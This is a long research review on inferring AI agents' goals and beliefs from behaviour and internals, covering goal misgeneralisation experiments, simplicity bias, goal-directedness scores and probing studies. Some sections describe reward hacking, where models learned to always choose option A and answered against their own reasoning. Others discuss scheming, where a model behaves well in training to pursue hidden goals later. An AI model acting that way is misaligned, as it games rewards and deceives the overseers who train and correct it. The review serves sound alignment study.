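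The result depends on how common the new situation was in training. With the same recovery rates at level 1, the observer could rule out the tablet if more than two-thirds of the training patients had been at that level. If half or fewer had been, no recovery rates would have let the observer rule it out.

When the agent sees some information about each case, such as the patient's age group, the unobserved cases matter even more, because any of them might belong to the age group in question after the intervention.

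Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The next table gives the lower limit on each treatment's advantage, and an entry above zero would let the observer rule out the other treatment.

| Situation | Injection's advantage is at least | Tablet's advantage is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
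| The system pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| In a new population, 90% of patients are at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| The rule for blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the second row are estimates from random sampling, which can miss the extremes. If the probabilities for each treatment may shift by 0.1, the exact limits are −0.6 and −0.9. In the proxy row, the system has its own idea of health, which agrees with the observer's at least nine times in ten when a patient recovers. The observer can therefore be somewhat unsure of the goal as well as the beliefs, but only because the observer knows how closely the two ideas of health agree. If nothing connected them, both limits would be −1, and the observer could infer nothing from the data.

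A further relaxation covers agents that overlook small differences between actions. The observer must then show that one action beats another by more than some margin λ. Other assumptions reduce the limits on what the observer can infer, such as that the agent is also grounded in environments where some variables have already been fixed, or that the observer knows part of the causal structure.

Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Suppose that a system intends to be fair if it believes that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour of a grounded agent is consistent with this belief, so an observer can never show from behaviour that the agent intends to be unfair in this sense.

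### Extracting a world model by varying the goal

Richens and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a sufficiently general agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment, and they give a procedure for extracting that model from the policy. Their agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

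Suppose the observer wants to know how often an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observer offers the agent a choice between two tasks, each of which requires trying $a$ in $s$ a hundred times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. If it goes left, it must land in $s'$ at most $k$ times, and if it goes right, it must land there more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the task it is more likely to complete, so it goes right when $k$ is small and left when $k$ is large, and it switches near the number of landings it should expect. If it switches at about $k$ = 30, the probability is about 0.3. Amin and Singh use a similar switching point in their lotteries, where the probabilities are known, to infer how much an agent values a state.

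The agent does not have to be perfect. If it achieves every goal of depth up to $n$ with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P$ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when $n$ = 101, and about 0.007 when $n$ = 10,001. The result assumes a finite, fully observable environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent that only pursues goals for the next step need not reveal any of these probabilities. Its choices might show that one action is more likely than another to reach a state, but not how likely either is.

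Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly observe. For randomising agents, Cifuentes requires δ to be below ½. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin to choose between left and right, then carry out its task perfectly. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half the best possible rate, but its first move would reveal nothing about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that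 a much smaller family of goals is enough.

### Why the two results do not conflict

The procedure recovers the probability that each of the agent's actions leads to each state. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer has the corresponding information from the start, because a grounded agent's model gives the right probabilities for every action. In the medical example, all of these probabilities are the same in models A and B, so the procedure would return the same answer for a system with either model. The models differ in how blood pressure affects recovery when something other than the system's own treatments sets it.

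Richens and colleagues make the same point with a state made up of two variables, $X$ and $Y$. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they usually don't show whether $X$ affects $Y$ at the same moment or $Y$ affects $X$. An agent can therefore handle every new goal in its environment without knowing the direction of the effect, though it may need that knowledge if somebody intervenes on $X$. Richens and Everitt found earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of environment must have learned a causal model. If the medical system could also prescribe the second drug, the drug's effect would be among the transition probabilities, and an observer could extract it.

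The procedure also relies on the agent pursuing whatever goal the observer gives it. If the agent disliked being in $s'$, it might go left too readily, and the observer would mistake its dislike for a belief that $s'$ is unlikely. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent does pursue the given goals and plans nearly optimally by its own model, the procedure recovers that model with the same limit on the error, even if the model is wrong.

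### Motives in a dungeon

Starace and Soule (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Multi-modal Approaches to Complex Player Profile Classification*, tested how much a trained classifier can infer from behaviour when the possible answers are given in advance. They had language models play characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, speed or wanderlust) and one of the nine moral alignments from *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". In an early version of the experiment, the classifier identified the motivation about 75 per cent of the time and the alignment about 30 per cent.

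The alignments, which Starace and Soule call "belief systems", are closer to values than to beliefs about facts. The experiment therefore compares two parts of what a character cares about, and doesn't test whether an observer can tell what the hiker believes about the wells.

In a larger, revised version, a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, explored a grid of 100 rooms containing moral dilemmas and treasure. Before each action it also asked a question about the room, and the classifiers had access to these questions. After filtering, 10,338 games remained. One neural network identified the motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Another identified the alignment 34 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. The networks' predictions captured 1.95 of the 2 bits needed to specify the motivation, but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed for the alignment.

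Many alignments lead to the same actions. A character may help a merchant out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep good and evil in balance. Betrayal has fewer possible explanations, and the network recognised chaotic evil characters 59 per cent of the time but lawful neutral ones only 23 per cent. One type of network's accuracy on alignments rose by less than four percentage points when far more rooms contained moral dilemmas and the questions were added.

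The experiment's design probably widened the gap. The instructions spelled out each motivation (for wealth-seekers, for instance, "If it has value, you must have it") but only referred the model to a rulebook for the alignments. Starace and Soule also kept only games in which, by their scoring, the character acted in line with its assigned profile at least 70 per cent of the time, which removed many of the hardest cases. They can't tell whether the behaviour lacked further information about alignment or their networks failed to find it.

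When Starace and Soule applied the same trained networks to games played by three other language models, accuracy fell from near-perfect to between 59 and 64 per cent for motivations, and to between 11 and 22 per cent for alignments. Accuracy on alignments was lowest for a larger Llama model, whose characters the network almost always labelled lawful good. This model played its roles well, but its questions averaged about 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model, so the networks had probably learned the original model's style as well as its characters' motives. Networks trained separately on each model's games might do better, but Starace and Soule did not try this.

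## Of the goals that fit its training, which does a trained network adopt?

Starace and Soule's networks learned from games in which the characters' motives always appeared together with one model's style, so the networks could rely on either the motives or the style. A trained agent's goal can go wrong in a similar way. If two goals require the same actions in every training situation, the agent earns the same reward whichever it pursues, and the difference appears only when the situation changes.

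### Coins, monsters and trees

The best-known case is the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of play, the agent reliably reached it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

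"Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the end wall" all fit the training levels. To tell the last two apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the coin experiment and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it was presumably hitting most of its coins by accident.

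Shah and colleagues also built two grid worlds. One has 14 by 14 cells and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points in a collision, which uses up the shield and destroys the monster. The researchers trained some agents on 25-step games, in which monsters are almost always present, and then let them play for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, shields were useless, but these agents still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Agents trained on 100-step games had encountered grids without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

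In the other grid world, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every tree it chops down. There is room for ten trees, and new ones grow faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 per cent with nine trees left, 9 per cent with one and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously and the world never resets, so "training" here means everything that has happened so far. At first the agent was too unskilled to use up the trees, and every improvement in its chopping increased its reward. It then became good enough to fell every tree in most copies of the world, and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when at least seven trees were standing.

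| Experiment | Goals that fitted training | Goal suggested by later behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Get the coin; go right; go to the end wall | Go right |
| Monsters | Prefer shields to apples only while there are monsters; always prefer shields; anything in between | Something in between |
| Trees | Chop slowly enough for the trees to grow back; chop as fast as possible | Chop as fast as possible, until the agent learned better |

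The 25-step games did contain evidence against always preferring shields, because apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent with that preference could still score well, and training does not find perfect policies.

The coin experiment is still the standard illustration of goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the concept. The researchers designed all three experiments to produce this failure, so the results show that it can happen but not how often.

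### Levels where the goals come apart

One remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and its rivals require different actions. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' version, scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough.

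A trainer who doesn't know which rival goals to expect may not think of situations that distinguish them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues therefore studied training methods that search for such situations. Suppose a mouse should find cheese, which lies in the corner in all but one level in a thousand, and returns run from 0 to 1. An agent that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. Ordinary training maximises the average return, so if it stops within 0.001 of the maximum, it may well produce this agent.

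The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) in any level θ:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta}\; \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

The corner-seeking agent may have a regret close to 1 in the rare levels, however rare they are. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will then pick those, so the agent has to learn about the cheese. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and this guarantee holds for any mix of levels the agent meets after training.

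In the experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until about 10 per cent of the levels had cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest was robust in all three test environments at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. However, it used the true best score for each level, which a trainer usually wouldn't know.

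When the same method had to estimate the best possible score from the highest one achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. The agent rarely scored well in the levels that mattered, so the estimate gave little indication of how much better the agent could do. These methods also need a way to find or construct levels that distinguish the goals, and a reward that is still correct in those levels.

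In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), after ordinary training, the agent continued to learn in unusual levels where the coin had been moved, but received no reward information there. The paper reports that the agent then generalised correctly. This method still requires the new levels, but doesn't require scoring them.

Shah and colleagues also mention keeping many policies that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the policies disagree. If the agent may act only when all of them agree, it could ask far too often.

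### Does the simplest goal win?

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* proposes that when training doesn't separate two goals, simplicity determines which one the agent adopts, and gives a geometrical reason. In a network with three parameters, the settings that produce a policy form a plane if the policy requires one parameter to have a particular value, and a line if it requires two. A search through the space of settings is more likely to run into the plane, which corresponds to the simpler policy.

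The same reasoning works with volumes. Suppose each constraint confines one parameter to a tenth of its range. A policy with three constraints then takes up a thousandth of parameter space, and one with five takes up a hundred-thousandth, regardless of how many other parameters there are. So a policy that needs fewer constraints takes up a larger region.

This is harder to apply to CoinRun. The post compares "pick up coin and go to end of level" with "go to end of level", which is clearly simpler. But the intended goal was only to get the coin, which is just as short. That goal may be harder for the network because it has to recognise a coin on the screen, which it doesn't need to do to run right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt substitute goals that are easier to learn, either because the network picks up the relevant features more easily or because the agent meets them more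 often. In their version of the keys and chests maze, only opening a chest earned a reward, but agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key once keys were plentiful.

How easily a network learns a feature depends on details that have little to do with a goal's simplicity. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained similar networks to find coloured shapes in mazes, and these mostly followed shape. "Find something yellow" and "find a cross" are about equally simple, so the difference presumably comes from the networks, the images or the training.

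### Evidence for a bias towards simple functions

The geometrical argument has better evidence when it is applied to the functions that networks compute. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote out its 128 answers as a string and estimated how far the string could be compressed.

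The probability $P(f)$ of getting a function $f$ fell roughly exponentially with its complexity $\tilde K(f)$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The number of functions, meanwhile, roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In an ordinary network the two effects nearly cancelled, so random parameters were about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. If one picked a function at random, without a network, it would almost certainly be complex.

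This bias affects what a network learns. Suppose training covers 64 of the 128 inputs. Then 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks did much better than chance when the correct function was simple. To check that the bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting some networks with a much wider spread of parameter values. These networks also learned the training data perfectly, but did significantly worse on new inputs when the correct function was simple.

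A bias towards simplicity can also favour functions that are too simple. With the ordinary network, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the correct one. This resembles an agent that learns "go right" when the designer wanted "get the coin". But the experiment used small networks learning to classify inputs from labelled examples, and it measured the complexity of functions and did not involve goals.

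### Does the order of learning matter more?

In a comment under *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a reader suggested thinking about "kinetics rather than energetics", terms borrowed from chemistry. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressures, but diamonds do not turn into graphite on any human timescale because there is no easy route from one to the other. Similarly, a network might end up with the policy it learns first, even if another policy occupies a huge region of parameter space.

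Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work that gives the original argument some support. For many networks and data sets, training found a given function about as often as random parameters that fit the data produced it. If the order of learning were decisive, these frequencies would differ more. But those networks started from random parameters and learned from a fixed set of examples. An agent's actions change what it learns from, as they did in the tree world, and a language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins.

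The post treats the tree world as an example of simple behaviour coming before complex behaviour, but the order may have arisen mainly because the agent had no reason to learn restraint until it could fell trees faster than they grew. The post also says that the result seems reproducible because there were 256 instances, but these were copies of the world in which a single policy was learning. Shah and colleagues do, however, report the same pattern in other runs.

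Brown and Young tested the effect of training history directly. They trained 12 agents to find one kind of object each, such as a red cross. They then made 96 copies of these agents and trained each copy to find another kind. Finally, they placed all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent with a single ranking of the objects. The researchers used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

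To explain these patterns, Brown and Young assume that an agent values an object by adding up the values of its features. Training on an object raises its total value $v$ to a fixed level $V$ and divides the increase among its features. In a simplified version, which ignores the fact that networks sometimes confuse features, the value of feature $i$ rises by

$$\Delta v_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}\,(V - v),$$

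where $\lambda_i$ is the speed at which the network learns to value that feature and the sum covers all the object's features.

For example, suppose a network learns shapes four times as fast as colours, and $V$ = 1. Training on a red cross gives crosses a value of 0.8 and red things 0.2. If the next goal is a red diamond, it already has a value of 0.2 because it is red. Training divides the remaining 0.8 in the same four-to-one ratio, so diamonds get 0.64 and red rises to 0.36. This agent would tend to choose a blue cross over a blue diamond, although its most recent training was on diamonds. If the training order were reversed, diamonds would have the higher value. If the two goals had shared no feature, both shapes would have ended up at 0.8.

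The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version based only on the last goal. But a version based on all the goals, without their order, did almost as well as the full model. Earlier training therefore mattered a good deal in these mazes, but its order explained only a small part of the variation. Each agent had only one training run, and all of them used the same kind of network.

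### Always choose A

Experiments with language models also suggest that a model's starting point affects which policy it learns. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn full reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. On a test with the answers shuffled, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way chose A about 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right. Copies trained with shuffled answers got about 67 per cent right.

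Training doesn't always lead to the simplest policy that fits. "Always choose A" is far simpler than solving mathematics problems, yet the larger Qwen2.5 models went on solving them. They could probably solve most of the problems from the start, and so had little extra reward to gain by switching to A. This can't be the whole explanation, because a Llama model with eight billion parameters got 82 per cent right after training with shuffled answers, yet chose A 94 per cent of the time after training in which A was always correct. The first stage of training may also have favoured the shortcut, since models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't write out any working.

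Some models could still solve the problems but did not use that ability to choose an answer. On about two-thirds of the test questions, a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters selected a wrong answer even though its written reasoning supported the correct one, as judged by another language model. Under a stricter check based only on the final number in the reasoning, this happened on 19 per cent of the questions.

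The habit also spread to other questions. In one moral dilemma, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B, so it was choosing by letter rather than content. Two hundred further steps of training with shuffled answers, which penalised the shortcut, restored some models. But two of the three copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84 per cent of 50 questions from other subjects.

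### A goal counts only through its policy

Mingard and colleagues' evidence is about the function a network computes, which for an agent is its policy. Reinforcement learning scores what the network does and adjusts the parameters to raise the score. A simple goal therefore has an advantage only if it leads to a policy that a larger share of parameter settings produce, or one that training reaches sooner.

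The three claims in the post's footnote were meant to connect the two, but the connection is unreliable. In the left-right environment with 1,000 random payments, the goal takes 32,000 bits to describe, yet its optimal policy is "always go right", so a bias towards simple policies would not count against that goal. In Feng and Zhong's logic tasks, by contrast, the goal is simple, but a network that has to answer quickly probably can't carry out the optimal policy. A bias towards simple policies would favour a cruder rule that earns a reasonable reward.

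The proposal works best for a network that contains a general planner and stores its goal separately. Two such networks with different goals could share everything else, so the one with the simpler goal would need fewer constraints. If a network consists of reflexes such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way", its goal is only an observer's description of its behaviour, and the length of that description has no effect on training.

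The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Yet the actor ran straight through the wall when it could. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the intended goal, even though they shared much of the same network, so the agent does not look like a planner with a single stored goal. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that it searches for ways to achieve a goal.

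### Would a schemer be simpler?

The distinction between goals and policies matters for an argument about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. In a 2023 report on scheming, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined whether a bias towards simplicity might favour schemers. A model that wants what its trainers want must share their goal, which could be complicated. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now protects its chance to pursue that goal later. The simplest goal that produces good behaviour in training may therefore be a schemer's.

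The schemer pays for its simpler goal with extra reasoning, because it has to work out that good behaviour serves its purposes. Shah and colleagues describe a similar pair of imaginary models, one that does what its designers intended and one that deceives them, and point out that both would behave identically in training. The reward can't decide between them, so the choice depends on which whole network training is more likely to produce. By description length, the schemer is simpler only if

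$$K(g_{\text{intended}}) - K(g_{\text{schemer}}) > r,$$

where the $g$'s are the two goals and $r$ is the length of whatever the schemer needs in order to connect its goal to good behaviour.

Both sides could be small. Suppose a capable model already has concepts for a million things, including what its trainers want, and stores its goal as a pointer to one of them. Any pointer takes at most about 20 bits, so a schemer can't save more than that. But a capable model may also be able to reason about its own training already, in which case $r$ could be only a few bits. If a network's probability halves with each extra bit, a 20-bit difference is a factor of a million, so even small errors in these estimates could reverse the conclusion. (These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure either side in a real model.)

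Running time is a clearer disadvantage for the schemer. A network can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, and any it uses to reason about its situation is not available for the task. That would lower its reward on tasks that need its full capacity, though it might make no difference on easy ones.

### Counting goals

Another argument for expecting schemers is that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Schemers can have a wide variety of goals, while non-schemers can have only benign ones, so on this argument training is more likely to produce a schemer.

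Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that the same method would prove that neural networks can't generalise, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on other inputs than succeed. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, for example, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training inputs, and only one of them is right about all the other inputs. Yet the networks generalised well when that function was simple. Belrose and Pope also object to treating a network's goal as drawn from a list of possible goals, when training produces a function.

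Some people who defend the worry about scheming accept that a strict count is weak evidence, since it gives every goal the same weight. They prefer a looser argument: many kinds of goal would lead to scheming, and nobody knows of a strong reason why training would avoid them all, so scheming deserves a substantial probability. This argument depends on how training weights the possibilities, which counting can't establish. If the weighting depends on parameter space, one should count parameter settings instead of goals or functions. Relatively many settings produce functions that generalise, but it is unknown how many produce schemers.

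Another reply is that networks generalise because researchers spent years finding methods that work, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Mingard and colleagues' results partly support this. Their networks with a wide spread of starting values had a weaker bias towards simple functions and generalised badly, so good generalisation depends on the builder's choices. But their ordinary networks were biased towards simple functions before any training, without special techniques to prevent overfitting.

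The CoinRun agent is a problem for both sides. "Go right in the first billion games and left after that" fits the training levels perfectly, as do endless variations on it, but the agent adopted the goal of always going right, one of the few that a person might have guessed in advance. Moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough to correct it in most cases. So weighting all the fitting goals equally is a poor way to predict what training produces, but the agent still adopted the wrong goal. The experiment also can't show whether scheming would be among the likely outcomes for a more capable model, because the CoinRun agent had no way to represent that it was being trained.

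## Does looking inside a model settle what its goal is?

Alice's poker hand fitted two opposite goals, and only the program she ran could show which one she had. Researchers with full access to a language model can record every number it computes as it writes, but the numbers are unlabelled, so any claim about what they represent needs separate evidence. Better tests of behaviour can also settle some questions without access to the model's workings.

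### Can't or won't

A model that builds a poor tower may be bad at building, or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures confuse the two by ignoring differences in capability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the capabilities it has towards a given goal. If $J$ is the average return, the score is

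$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{J_{\text{actual}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{capable}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

where $J_{\text{random}}$ is what random actions earn and $J_{\text{capable}}$ is what the model would earn if it made full use of its capabilities.

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm, and a random pair averages 16 cm. If the model measures well enough to average 17.8 cm but its towers average only 17 cm, it scores 1/1.8, or about 0.56. A model that measures less accurately and could average only 17 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

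To estimate $J_{\text{capable}}$, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the parts of the task separately. In one part, the model estimated the height of a single block from noisy measurements, with no limit on the number of measurements. They recorded its errors, then simulated a builder that made similar errors and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random mishaps and irrelevant Wikipedia extracts.

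Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 did not make full use of their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what it seemed capable of.

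The method assumes a model tries harder on the small tasks than on the large one. This is a normative assumption, like assuming the chess player wants to win at draughts. If a model also holds back on the small tasks, the estimate of its capability is too low and its score is too high. A low score doesn't prove a lack of interest either, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, a goal that would conflict with measuring every block ten times.

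### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internal activity of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a complete map of a grid as text and told it to reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible. It chose one step at a time. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 to 15 cells a side and from no inner walls to a dense maze.

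On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Wall density had a larger effect, with 100 per cent of moves optimal on open grids and 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A stored list of moves would fail after such changes, so this is some evidence that the goal in the prompt was guiding the model.

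The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were suboptimal, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key. Some of these would have gone that way by chance, since every step on an open grid leads either nearer to the key or further from it.

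In a third grid, two paths to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Doing so did not lengthen the path, so this preference is compatible with wanting only to reach the goal quickly. Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the model took the same path in a matching grid without a key, so part of the preference may have been for the path itself. The model reached the goal slightly less often with the key than without it (71.4 against 75.5 per cent).

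An observer could say that the model weakly desires keys, as one might say of the agents that hoarded keys in Langosco and colleagues' maze. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which described how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that applied this advice carelessly would also drift towards a useless key. Running the same grids without the advice would help distinguish the two explanations.

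### Reading the model's map

Arghal and colleagues used *probes* to find out what the model represented. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Theirs took the activity at the end of the prompt and the coordinates of a cell, and predicted whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The predictions for all the cells together make a decoded map.

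The best probe classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. It tended to label several neighbouring cells as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two cells from the true position, even on the largest grids. A simpler, linear probe classified only 39 per cent correctly on grids where the best probe reached 76 per cent, so the information was present but took some computation to extract.

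A wrong move on the real grid might be a sensible one on the model's internal map. The researchers therefore calculated the optimal moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. In the table, a decoded map explains a mistake if the wrong move would have been optimal on that map.

| Cells per side | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes the decoded map explains |
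| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is the same distinction between inability and lack of interest, made here using evidence about the agent's beliefs.

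The evidence is weaker than the last column suggests, because the real grid predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every grid size. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61 to 87 per cent were right on the real grid, depending on its size. So the decoded map often contained errors that did not affect the model's choices. A wrong map can mean either that the model has a wrong belief or that the probe misread a correct one, and the comparison can't fully separate the two. The researchers got a better fit by allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, which they take as evidence that the model plans under uncertainty. Some of that improvement may be automatic, because a move is more likely to count as optimal when there are more candidates.

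They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time from the model's activity just before its written reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time from the activity just after it. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. From the activity before reasoning, the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat because real routes often continue in one direction, but the result suggests that the model had a rough plan beyond its next move.

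After the model wrote out its reasoning, the map was harder to decode and the next move was easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings to choosing an action. Someone who looked only before or only after the reasoning would therefore miss part of what the model represented.

### Knowing where the goal is

A probe may find information that the model never uses. To check, researchers can copy internal activity from one run into another and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues did this with pairs of grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was. In 456 attempts, copying a single layer's activity never changed the model's move. Copying every layer at once did change it, but this replaces so much of the model's activity that it doesn't show which part mattered. The experiment therefore didn't establish that the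 model uses what the probes decode.

Even if the model does use the decoded map, the map doesn't reveal the model's goal, because it would be equally useful to a model trying to reach the goal cell, stay away from it, or collect keys on the way. In this experiment, the researchers already knew the goal because they had marked the goal cell in the prompt and told the model to go there. The probes help to explain how the model pursued that goal.

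A probe's designers determine what it can find. Arghal and colleagues' probe had to sort every cell into categories they had chosen. If the model divided the grid differently, for example into promising and unpromising regions, the probe would still have returned a map of agents, goals and walls.

Rajcic and Søgaard have more general objections to reading goals from a network's internals. One is that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

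They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But a network's weights determine everything it does, and running it on a few examples from each task should usually reveal which task it had learned. The weights therefore probably contained this information in a form the classifier couldn't detect. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that a probe trained on some networks will work on others. It is a weaker reason to doubt a probe trained and tested on the same model, as in the grid study, or the classifier in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, which used internal activity instead of weights.

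Their other objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse may have learned to search for cheese while representing only "something yellow". Its internals would be the same in a world where the yellow things were lemons, so an observer needs to know about the mouse's surroundings and history to say that it is looking for cheese. This limits what any internal evidence can establish. Learning that the mouse represents only yellowness would still be useful, because the observer could predict that it will chase a lemon.

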